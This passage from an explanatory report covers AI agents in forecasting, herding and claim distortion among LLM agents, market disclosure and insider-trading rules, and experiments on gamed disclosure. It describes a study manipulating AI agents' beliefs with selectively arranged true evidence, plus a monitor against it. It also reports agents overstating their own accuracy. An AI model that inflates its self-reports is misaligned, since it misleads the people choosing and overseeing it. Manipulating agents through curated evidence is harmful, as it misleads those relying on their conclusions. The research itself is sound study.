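Teams with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for teams without it, and their average error was 25% lower. The agent made no significant difference to forecasts of the total number of runs, which people found harder. In a joint analysis of both kinds of question, even the improvement on winners was not quite significant (p = 0.073). Most of the researchers work for Unanimous AI, which develops this kind of agent.

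The experiment measured each team's accuracy separately. A manager who averaged several teams' forecasts could check the sources attached to the agents' messages to see whether the agents had given every team the same web page.

Replacing peer discussion with an AI may work less well than adding one to the discussion. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, compared forecasts by nearly 300 managers and executives who had consulted either their peers or ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT made worse forecasts. The study compared two kinds of advice, so it can't show whether knowing more about ChatGPT's sources would have helped.

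### Herding among AI agents

AI agents can also copy one another, at least when they see only what others chose. Hashemi and colleagues adapted an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. They asked 13 AI models to recommend songs from a list of 48. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Some agents worked independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song had already received. For each model, the researchers ran 16 separate populations of 720 agents that saw these totals, to test whether the same songs would succeed each time.

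In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. This was true of all 13 when the list put popular songs first. The totals pulled recommendations away from independent judgment about nine times as far as in the human experiment without that ordering, and about four times as far with it. Models designed to reason before answering herded less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Groups of AI agents were also less able than groups of people to correct an early mistake.

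Comparisons with people are rough because the people heard the songs, while the agents only read the lyrics. Musical taste has no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises another doubt about such results. It revisits an experiment in which a model read a summary of how many other agents had chosen each answer, and argues that advanced models recognise this set-up from classic psychology experiments and behave as expected. When agents instead had to work out others' opinions from a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and sometimes disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues' agents influenced one another, unlike the model in the revisited experiment, but they also read explicit totals. Their results may therefore apply better to agents that see a running tally than to agents that talk to each other.

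The number of other agents an agent sees also matters. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents on a simulated social network decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Knowing how agents responded to the proportion of accounts that had shared a post was not enough to predict how far it would spread, because the number of accounts also affected their decisions. If forecasting agents behave this way, four agreeing reports out of eight could influence them differently from two out of four, even when all the reports come from one source.

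### AI agents that exchange reasons

Exchanging forecasts and reasons seems to help a little when the agents are different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three models 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts with their reasons, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. The models in a group received either the same background information or different parts of it.

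The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better.

| Group | Before exchange | After exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
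| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The fall from 0.501 to 0.481 is equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. This was the only significant change of the four, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Copies of one model did not improve, perhaps because they made the same mistakes.

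The experiment was a poor test of whether agents can pool facts. Having more background information did not significantly improve the models' initial forecasts, so sharing it was very unlikely to improve their revised ones. An AI had extracted this information from forecasters' comments on Metaculus, and Schneider and Schramm suggest that its summaries may have left out important nuances.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* describes a test in which three copies of GPT-5.4 mini answered 375 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using up to 30 documents per question. The researchers gave all three agents the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. The agents then exchanged forecasts and excerpts from their reasoning.

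| Evidence and exchange | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Partly different evidence, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Partly different evidence, exchange of forecasts only | 0.211 |
| Partly different evidence, exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| The same, with another round of exchange | 0.196 |
| Identical evidence, exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.193 |

Exchanging numbers helped only when the agents also exchanged reasons. The paper's theoretical explanation, that numbers alone can't add information, is too strong when agents hold different evidence. In the cascade example, a forecast of 70% instead of 92.7% was enough to reveal what the third colleague knew. The agents may have been unable to infer that much from a number, since they didn't know how good the evidence behind it was.

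Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Over three runs of the method with partly different evidence and shared reasons, the Brier score averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009. The scores for identical evidence (0.193) and after another round (0.196) are both within one standard deviation of that average. The benefit of sharing reasons is more convincing than the benefit of dividing up the evidence or of stopping after one exchange.

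Dividing the evidence kept the agents from agreeing completely. The variance of their forecasts fell by 73% after the exchange, compared with at least 90% when they all had the same documents. It also fell by at least 90% when the researchers divided the documents at random, so the choice of common documents also mattered.

### How a claim loses its support

An agent's reasons can stop matching the evidence as other agents repeat them. Suppose the central bank's minutes record that two officials could support a cut if inflation falls further. One agent summarises this as "some officials support a cut", and the next as "officials support a cut". A forecaster who reads only the last version won't know how many officials could support a cut, or that their support depends on inflation falling further.

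Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured such changes by passing claims through chains of five AI agents. They took the claims from a fact-checking dataset and chose ones that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, without receiving any new evidence. In one version, agents passed on only text, while in the other they also passed on a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and previous steps.

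| Chain of five agents | Claims with unchanged meaning, text only | Claims with unchanged meaning, with the record |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

Agents that had only text added details, dropped them or reversed the claim's meaning. After the chain of five different models, 20.7% of the summaries contradicted the original claim, compared with 2.1% when the agents had the record. When one model handled every step, most of the distortion occurred at the first agent, which left only 74.7% of claims unchanged.

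The record may not account for all of the benefit. Agents that received it also had to return the claim in a separate field of a structured form, which could have encouraged them to copy the wording. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately, so the benefit could come from the source, the evidence, the "unsupported" label or the form. They used small open-weight models and did not ask them for forecasts.

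Records can also deteriorate: in the mixed chain, Mistral 7B preserved the complete record in only 64.6% of cases. The next model did so in 99.9%, but the test compared its output only with the record it had received, so earlier losses could go unnoticed. Storing the original record outside the conversation would prevent these losses. Software would still need to recognise which later claims depend on that record after agents have summarised, combined or stored them in memory. Wang and colleagues describe reliable tracking of this kind as an unsolved problem.

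The record could help a forecaster because an unsupported claim keeps its "unsupported" label even after five agents have repeated it. The experiment didn't test whether recipients would give such a claim less weight.

### What the experiments varied

The studies above changed other things, and no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned whether forecasting teams saw the sources of their members' forecasts.

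| Study | What the researchers varied or compared |
|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Whether people saw others' estimates |
| Gürçay and colleagues | Whether people discussed the question, and whether pay depended on individual or group accuracy |
| Zercher and colleagues | Whether a team had a chatbot, and how much the chatbot knew |
| Schumann and colleagues | Whether an agent that always cited its sources took part |
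| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Whether people consulted ChatGPT or their peers |
| Schneider and Schramm | Which models were in a group, and what information each received |
| *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* | How the agents' evidence overlapped, and whether they exchanged reasons |
| Cao and Dou | Whether claims carried a record that included their source |

Among the team experiments, only Cao and Dou's varied source disclosure, but it did so as part of a larger change and did not involve forecasts. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment that put AI members into teams without telling anyone. It varied only the number and personality of the AI members, so no team learned about them before its discussion. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes an experiment that varied what people learned about an AI's accuracy, but each person worked alone with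 the AI. Metales and colleagues used notes about copied reports to vary disclosure of a shared source, but they gave the notes to single AI models instead of teams.

To test the effect of showing sources directly, experimenters could let every team exchange forecasts and reasons, and randomly decide for each question whether members also see the sources. Members would need to have the same evidence either way, since a link to a useful document also gives them new information. Members should share a source on some questions and have separate ones on others, because a good team would discount agreement only when the source is shared.

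Such a test would need about 1,070 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.01 improvement in log loss, if it compared the same groups with and without disclosure. That improvement is half the gain that Schneider and Schramm found from exchange between different models, and the estimate assumes that results would vary from question to question as much as theirs did. AI agents could answer that many questions in a day, but teams of people would need a long tournament.

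## What market disclosure rules require and what they achieve

Markets also combine forecasts, and the law requires some participants to disclose information that a colleague in a meeting could keep private. On a prediction market, people trade *event contracts*, which typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents serves as a forecast of about a 70% chance. Share and bond prices also reflect forecasts, though of many things at once. Traders add information to a price by buying or selling, usually without giving a reason. Few market disclosure rules require them to give one, and most instead cover who traded, how much, or what they stood to gain.

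### Published recommendations

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (European Commission, 2016) comes closest to a legal duty to disclose sources. Since July 2016, anyone who produces an investment recommendation has had to indicate "all substantially material sources of information" clearly and prominently, and point out any source whose reliability is in doubt. They must separate facts from estimates and opinions, label forecasts as forecasts and state the main assumptions behind them. They must also name the people who produced the recommendation and disclose any interest that could reasonably impair its objectivity.

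Suppose the six colleagues' firm published their rate-cut forecasts with a recommendation to buy bonds. The colleague who already owns such bonds would have to disclose that. The four who took their 80% from an AI model should arguably list the model as a source, since it supplied nearly the whole forecast. But the regulation doesn't mention AI or define how important a source must be to count as "substantially material".

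The rules for people who pass on other people's recommendations can help readers avoid counting the same recommendation twice. A summary must identify the original recommendation, and anyone who substantially alters a recommendation must describe the change in detail. A reader of three summaries could therefore discover that they all came from one analyst. The reader may still not learn that separate recommendations relied on the same earlier source.

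Professional analysts must also list all their recommendations from the previous 12 months, with any price targets and the market prices at the time. Readers can use this list to calculate a track record themselves. The sources an analyst lists are declared provenance, which readers must mostly take on trust, but a regulator can require the producer to substantiate any recommendation.

The main US rule, *Regulation AC* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a research report from a broker or dealer to include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects their personal views. The analyst must also disclose whether any of their pay was related to those views. The rule doesn't require analysts to disclose where a view came from, so an analyst could copy an AI model's forecast, believe it, and truthfully certify it as their personal view.

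The SEC adopted the rule in 2003, after settlements with large Wall Street firms that it had accused of publishing misleading research. Thirteen years later, Compliance Week reported almost no sign of enforcement until the SEC charged an analyst named Grom, who neither admitted nor denied the agency's findings. The lack of cases could mean that analysts rarely lie about their views, or that regulators can seldom prove what somebody privately believed.

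### Trades by company insiders

US law requires a company's directors, officers and holders of more than 10% of its shares to report their trades in those shares. According to the eCFR's *Reporting transactions and holdings*, they must normally file the report, Form 4, before the end of the second business day after the trade. The company must post it on its website by the end of the next business day and keep it there for at least a year. If the insider trades under a plan made in advance and doesn't choose the date, the filing deadline can be as late as the fifth business day after the trade.

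Form 4 shows who traded, how much and at what price, but not what the insider knew. About the closest it comes to disclosing a source is a box, added in 2023, for trades made under a prearranged trading plan. A ticked box suggests that the insider decided on the trade earlier, not in response to recent news.

Since 18 March 2026, the duty has also covered directors and officers of foreign companies with shares registered in the United States. In the release announcing the change, *Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act Disclosure* (2026), the SEC counted about 1,112 such companies and estimated that between 3,700 and 21,000 people would have to file, depending on the method. It expected the reports to make share prices reflect more information and to deter trading on inside information, but acknowledged that it couldn't quantify many of these effects and that the research mostly covers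 domestic companies, whose insiders face additional restrictions.

### How an insider trades when every trade becomes public

An insider who plans to trade again has a reason to make the first trade hard to interpret. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) works out the best way to do this by adding a disclosure rule to Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading.

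The shortest case has two rounds of trading. A share's true value, v, follows a normal distribution with mean p₀ and variance Σ. Only the insider knows v until the end. In each round, the insider orders x shares and other traders order a random number, u, with mean 0 and variance σ². A dealer sees only the total, x + u, and sets the price equal to the expected value of v given that total. After the first round, the insider must report the order they placed in it, x₁, and the dealer corrects the price before the second round.

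Suppose the insider simply bought in proportion to the gap between the true value and the price, so that x₁ = β(v − p₀). The dealer could divide the reported trade by β and learn v exactly, which would leave the insider nothing to earn in the second round. But if the dealer trusted reports that much, the insider could report a misleading trade and then exploit the mistaken price. Neither arrangement is stable. The insider therefore adds a random number of shares z, with mean 0:

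x₁ = β(v − p₀) + z.

The dealer sets a first price of p₀ + λ₁(x₁ + u₁), and corrects it to p₀ + γx₁ after the report. In the second round, the dealer raises the price by λ₂ for each share ordered. The insider no longer has any future profit to protect, so adds no random trade. The expected profit over both rounds is

x₁(v − p₀ − λ₁x₁) + (v − p₀ − γx₁)² / (4λ₂).

The insider will choose x₁ partly at random only if every choice gives the same expected profit. The terms containing x₁ and x₁² must therefore cancel, which requires γ = 2λ₂ and λ₁ = λ₂. The dealer reacts twice as strongly to a reported trade as to an order of unknown origin only if the insider's trades vary exactly as much as everyone else's. Together with the dealer's pricing rule, these conditions give

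β = σ / √(2Σ), variance of z = σ² / 2, λ₁ = λ₂ = √(Σ/8) / σ.

Half the variance in the insider's first trade comes from information and half from camouflage.

For example, suppose the share's value has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, and other people's orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth $110 starts with an order for 707 shares and adds a random number to it, with a standard deviation of 707. If the random number is 0, the insider buys 707 shares, the report of that trade moves the price to $105, and the insider then buys another 707. The insider's expected profits in this case are $5,303 in the first round and $1,768 in the second.

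If the random number is −1,000, the insider sells 293 shares for less than they are worth. The report of the sale lowers the price to $97.93, and the insider buys 1,707 shares in the second round. The insider loses $3,232 in the first round and earns $10,303 in the second. The total is $7,071 either way, so camouflage costs the insider nothing on average. An insider with this information would sell in the first round about 16% of the time.

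Solving the model with and without the reporting duty shows what disclosure changes in this example.

| | No disclosure | Disclosure after each trade |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's expected profit | $8,776 | $7,071 |
| Uncertainty left after the first trade, before any report | 69% | 75% |
| Uncertainty left when the second round starts | 69% | 50% |
| Uncertainty left after the second trade, before any report | 35% | 25% |

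The percentages are shares of the initial variance. Disclosure cuts the insider's profit by 19%, and the other traders keep the difference because the dealer only breaks even. The price reflects the insider's information sooner, as Huddart and colleagues found for any number of rounds. Until the first report arrives, however, the camouflage makes the price slightly less accurate than it would be without the rule, so a short reporting deadline matters.

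The model has a single insider who can buy or sell any amount. In *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders*, Gelsomini finds that insiders with limited holdings can earn more when they must disclose. This makes sense for an insider who has already bought as many shares as they can, because a report that moves the price toward the true value lets them sell at a profit sooner. The single-insider model also leaves out a US rule that makes domestic insiders give up profits from buying and selling within six months. Foreign directors and officers don't face that rule, so the model may describe their incentives better.

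### Copying disclosed trades

Once a trade is public, other people can copy it. In the example, someone who took the insider's first trade at face value would infer twice as much from it as the dealer does, because they would treat the camouflage as information. They would also sell when the insider sold, which would help the insider buy more cheaply later.

Real insiders' trades can give useful information to people who copy them. In its release on foreign insiders, the SEC cites evidence that such trades are informative even at companies with a few large owners or weaker governance. It adds that a report's effect on the share price may depend on the type of transaction. Someone who copied every reported trade would therefore copy some that reveal little, such as a sale planned months earlier.

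Choosing which traders to copy by their past profits is also risky. If 1,000 people each make ten even-odds bets at random, about one of them will win all ten. The traders at the top of a ranking may have taken large risks and been lucky, so showing traders' profits can lead people to copy the boldest ones instead of the best informed.

A hundred traders who copy another trader add volume but no new evidence for anyone who reads the price as a forecast. Their trades can still make the price more accurate if the first trader was right and the price had adjusted too little. If the price had already adjusted fully, the copiers push it too far, just as the manager went too far by counting one AI answer four times.

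### Markets that hide traders' names

Hiding who made each trade makes informed traders harder to follow, which protects their reward for research. Suppose the insider in the two-round example is instead an outside researcher who must spend $8,000 to learn the share's true value. Before that expense, the researcher can expect a profit of $8,776 if the trades stay secret but only $7,071 if each trade must be reported, so the research is worth doing only if the trades stay secret. The reporting rule, which brings an insider's information into the price faster, would keep this information out altogether because the researcher would have no reason to gather it.

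Naming the trader can therefore help people interpret a trade but discourage future trades. Company insiders usually learn about their firm through their jobs, so the market may lose little information when they have to report their trades. A prediction-market trader who pays for data or polls is more like the researcher. That is a reason to expect some information to be lost if all such traders had to use their own names, but the example can't show how much.

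### What prediction markets reveal, and to whom

Polymarket's original exchange records trades on a public blockchain, a shared database that anyone can read. Observers can follow an account's purchases almost immediately and work out its past profits. But the record identifies the account only by a string of characters, and doesn't show who owns it or the source of the forecast behind its trades.

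Kalshi, the largest US prediction market, collects information about its traders but keeps it private. According to Washenko's *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets* (2026), the company announced in June 2026 that it would ask for employment details as a precaution against insider trading. Traders report these details themselves, so they can lie. According to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), Kalshi also searches employment records, social media and lists of paid campaign staff for links between suspicious traders and the events they bet on. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026.

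A new federal rule will separate public from private disclosure in a similar way. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US event contracts, approved it on 23 November 2026. In the investor newsletter *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, Gayed (2026) explains that exchanges will have to publish the time, quantity and price of each trade as soon as technologically practicable. They will also have to send the CFTC daily files with each trader's name, contact details, occupation and employer. The files must also identify anyone with a financial interest of at least 10% in the account.

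The new reporting regime starts on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), and Gayed puts the deadline for the identity files about ten months later. According to *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, the CFTC wants this information to help detect insider trading, people who trade with themselves to fake activity, and schemes that use similar contracts on several exchanges.

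The table compares these arrangements.

| Rule or practice | What it reveals | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2016/958 | Main sources, assumptions, authors and interests | Readers | With the recommendation |
| Regulation AC | Whether the analyst holds the stated views, and any related pay | Readers | With the report |
| Form 4 | The insider's name and trade | Everyone | Usually within two business days |
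| Polymarket's blockchain | An account's trades, without the owner's name | Everyone | Almost immediately |
| Kalshi's questions | The trader's employment | Kalshi | For some bets |
| CFTC identity files | The trader's name, occupation, employer and backers | The CFTC | Daily, from late 2027 |

Only the EU regulation requires disclosure of the source of a view. A trader's employer can hint at the source, since a central bank employee who bets on a rate cut may know something about the decision. But if four traders had all asked the same AI model about the cut, none of the rules for trades would reveal that.

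### The cases and bills of 2026

US law treats inside information about commodities and events more leniently than inside information about shares. The main provision is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which prohibits fraud and deception. Levin, Deegan and colleagues explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (2026) that the rule creates no general duty for traders to disclose what they know before trading. Trading on confidential information is generally illegal if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. Exchanges can set stricter rules of their own.

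The law lets traders keep some information private so that they can hedge against price changes. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* gives the example of an airline that uses a futures contract to fix the price of its jet fuel. Only the airline knows its flight plans. If it had to publish them before trading, it could hardly protect itself against higher prices.

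In the first criminal case over insider trading in event contracts, federal prosecutors accused an Army special forces soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, of betting on Polymarket that a US raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would succeed. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. A month later, prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had made about $1.2 million on contracts about the company's unpublished list of the year's top searches. Kalshi also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races.

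A House committee opened an investigation, and members of Congress introduced at least eight bills. Most of the bills would apply some version of securities law's insider-trading rules to prediction markets, according to *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026).

### Whether informed traders should be welcome

Macey and Enriques, who teach law at Yale and Bocconi, oppose copying those rules. They argue that insider-trading law for shares exists to protect companies' property in their own information, not to make all traders equally well informed. Share markets also finance businesses and hold households' savings, while prediction markets do neither. The only useful product of a prediction market is the probability in the price, which better-informed traders improve.

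They also think the problem is small. They cite research that flagged fewer than 1,000 of 1.7 million accounts, with about 0.2% of trading volume. By comparison, researchers estimate that insider trading occurs before one in five mergers. They also report that consistently skilled traders, who run about 3% of accounts, are responsible for most of the price's accuracy. The number of people in a market is therefore a poor guide to its effective number of forecasts.

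Macey and Enriques worry more about traders who can change the outcome, such as a referee who bets on the next call or a chief executive who bets on which words they will use. They compare this with life insurance. In 1774, Parliament banned insurance policies that were bets on strangers' lives, instead of relying on prosecutions for murder. Macey and Enriques would likewise bar exchanges, by default, from listing contracts that invite corruption. They would leave most rules on traders' conduct to the exchanges and use existing law against people who steal secrets.

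There is a strong case against insider trading even for someone who cares only about accurate forecasts, because insiders profit at the expense of the people they trade with, and those people may stop trading. In a standard model by Glosten and Milgrom (1985), a dealer quotes prices for a contract that pays $1 if an event with even odds happens. A fraction α of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. To break even, the dealer must sell at (1 + α)/2 dollars and buy at (1 − α)/2.

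If 2% of traders are insiders, the dealer sells at 51 cents. A researcher whose evidence justifies a probability of 57% would buy, and the purchase would make the price more accurate. If 20% are insiders, the dealer sells at 60 cents and the researcher doesn't buy. The price then becomes very accurate once an insider trades, perhaps the day before the event, but it may have been less accurate for weeks beforehand, when a forecast would have been more useful. The SEC similarly argues that trading shares on inside information can make investors less willing to trade and prices less efficient.

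The 0.2% figure doesn't refute this argument, because insiders choose the contracts on which they know the answer. Their share could be negligible across the whole market and still be large in a contract on the winner of a reality show filmed months earlier. ABC News reports that Kalshi's bettors predicted the latest winner of *Survivor* with remarkable accuracy. The comparison with mergers is also uneven, because one figure includes only accounts that looked suspicious, while the other is an estimate of all insider trading, including undetected trades.

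Trading on some secrets can also do harm by revealing them through the market price. A large bet on a coming raid, for example, could make the forecast more accurate and so warn the target. Macey and Enriques would leave such cases to national-security and fraud law. Supporters of strict market rules can reply that prosecutors must first find the leaker, and that identity records and trade surveillance help them do so.

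A rule excluding contracts that insiders could influence would in principle exclude contracts on a cut in the central bank's interest rate, because a small committee sets that rate. This would lose one of the most useful forecasts these markets produce. Banning the committee and its staff from trading would keep the forecast, but that is a rule about traders' conduct, and an exchange that earns fees from trading may not enforce it as firmly as a regulator would.

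Both sides would punish people for trading on stolen information and stop referees from betting on their own matches. They disagree about whether people should be allowed to trade on inside information they didn't steal, and about who should police them. The effect of a ban on informed trading on accuracy probably varies by contract, with more benefit where insiders would drive out many independent researchers and more harm where few people would do research anyway. No study cited by either side measures this trade-off contract by contract.

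On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved another final rule, on which event contracts exchanges may list. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes it as replacing blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. The test makes the listing decision more important, as Macey and Enriques want, but it may not exclude the particular contracts that worry them.

### Whether anyone must label a forecast or trade as AI-made

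No securities or prediction-market rule in force in late 2026 appears to require a public label on forecasts or trades produced by an AI. The EU regulation on recommendations requires disclosure of the people involved by name and of the material sources, which might include a model. Regulation AC and Form 4 have no place to disclose a model. In the CFTC's future identity files, an AI agent's trade would presumably appear under the name of the person who owns the account.

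General AI laws come closer to requiring disclosure of a forecast's source, at least for published text. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. An interest-rate forecast written by a model and published automatically on a website would probably qualify. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so an analyst who checked the model's forecast before publication could leave the label off. China has required AI services to label generated text since September 2025. Neither law requires the label to name the evidence behind a forecast.

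The nearest equivalent for trades is Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590, which since 2018 has required investment firms to tell regulators which person or computer algorithm made each investment decision. A trade chosen by an AI model alone would carry a code for an algorithm, as would one chosen by a simple formula. Each firm assigns its own codes, so if four firms traded on the advice of the same AI model, the regulator would see four different codes and nothing to show that the trades shared a source.

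## How disclosure is gamed and what makes gaming harder

If a manager gives overlapping forecasts less weight, forecasters have a reason to hide the overlap. For example, two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 2 / (1 + 0.8), or 1.11, independent forecasts under the effective-number formula, but they count as 2 if the forecasters hide the overlap.

### Which payments reward hiding a source

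Suppose a firm divides a $1,000 bonus among three equally accurate forecasters in proportion to their influence on the group's forecast. Two of them used the same AI model, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the third worked independently. If the manager knows this, the pair together gets 52.6% of the weight, so each of the two earns $263 and the third earns $474. If the manager believes all three are independent, each earns $333. Hiding the AI therefore earns each of the pair an extra $70 and costs the third forecaster $141.

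The manager sees the overlap only if both forecasters name the model, so either one can hide it by keeping quiet. A forecaster gains $70 by keeping quiet if the other names the model, and gains nothing by naming it if the other keeps quiet.

In this example, hiding the source affects the manager's confidence more than the group's accuracy. If each forecast has an error variance of 1, the best combination has an error variance of 0.47 and an equally weighted average has 0.51. But a manager who believes the forecasts are independent expects 0.33.

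Paying people for their own Brier scores doesn't directly reward either hiding or disclosing a source, since the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster competing for a prize may still keep a good source secret so that rivals can't use it. Paying everyone for the group's accuracy does reward disclosure, but the incentive is weak for a forecaster with a larger stake elsewhere, like the colleague with the bonds.

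### Hidden, multiplied and borrowed sources

The easiest way to hide a shared source is to cite only other, genuine sources. The four colleagues who asked the AI about the rate cut could name the central bank's minutes and leave out the AI. The omission alone wouldn't prove dishonesty, because they might have forgotten.

A forecaster can also make one source look like several. Bara warns that a coalition could invent separate origins for the same evidence. For example, a company could publish one forecast through three newsletters and then cite all three. If the forecast is right 70% of the time and the event had even odds beforehand, a reader who treats the newsletters as independent will put the event's probability at 92.7% instead of 70%.

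Claiming a prestigious source takes even less work. As described earlier, Kawada and Kellis found that AI models gave an answer extra weight when a message just said it came from a calculator. Exaggerated claims can also affect which AI agent gets the work. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, cites a finding by Prakash that choosing agents by their self-reported quality can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and says so, while another is right 60% of the time but claims 95%. A manager who believes both claims picks the second agent and gets 60% accuracy, whereas choosing between them at random would average 70%.

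### True facts that suggest a false conclusion

A forecaster can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a colleague finds ten independent pieces of evidence about a rate cut, each right 70% of the time. Five point to a cut and five point the other way, so the correct probability is still 50%. If the colleague shows the manager only the five that point to a cut, and the manager thinks there are no others, the manager's odds of a cut become (0.7/0.3)⁵, or 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

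Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested a related trick on AI agents. They took 1,090 rumours that had circulated on Twitter during six news events. For each rumour, one AI agent collected true material, a second arranged it into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts against the original records and requested revisions. The posts did not present the rumour as an established fact. Another agent, acting as a personal analyst, read the posts and wrote down its conclusions before seeing the rumour. It then judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

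One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The analyst inferred that he had died first, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths.

Twelve of the 14 models tested as analysts accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. How the facts were arranged mattered a lot. For rumours about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, the full procedure led to acceptance in 77.0% of cases, against 26.8% when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt. A majority vote of five analysts still accepted more than half of the rumours, as did an AI judge that read the analysts' reports alongside the posts. All five analysts had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

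The experiment measured whether models accepted claims that the posts didn't establish. These claims weren't necessarily false, and some were reasonable guesses. In one case, the posts said that radar contact with a plane had been lost and gave a time of 9:39, and the model concluded that contact had been lost at 9:39. A forecaster could express the remaining doubt as a probability, but these models were often overconfident. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of the runs ended with the model accepting the claim after reporting a confidence of 0.8 or more.

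Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim, without the reader having to add assumptions. Showing its assessment to four models improved the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The check works best for claims about a single fact, such as a number or an identity, which made up about three quarters of the rumours. It would be less suitable for forecasts, because a good forecast often combines several facts, none of which supports the conclusion alone, and the monitor would flag that sound reasoning too.

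In the example of the colleague with ten pieces of evidence, a record of everything the colleague read would be more useful to the manager. A manager who knows that five more pieces exist can ask to see them. If the colleague refuses, the manager can guess that the withheld pieces point the other way, which brings the probability back to 50%.

### Exaggerating after admitting a conflict of interest

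Advisers who truthfully disclose a private interest may then give worse advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and results.

Each of the 147 student participants acted as either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each contained between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received a written suggestion from an adviser and then estimated the jar's value. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of this second group, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid.

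| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average distance between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
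| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Among advisers who gained from high estimates, disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators moved only another $2.47 away from the advice, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Their errors grew significantly. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, though these differences were not quite significant (p = 0.052 and 0.07).

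The jars were worth $18.16 on average, almost exactly the average estimate with disclosure. The two matched because people tended to underestimate the jars, and the inflated advice made up for it. Individual estimates were nevertheless further from the truth with disclosure than without it. The coincidence makes the experiment a poor test of discounting, since an estimator who sensibly distrusted high advice could end up further from the right answer.

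A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested an average of about $204,000, while those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time disclosure did lead estimators to discount the advice significantly, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than they did without disclosure.

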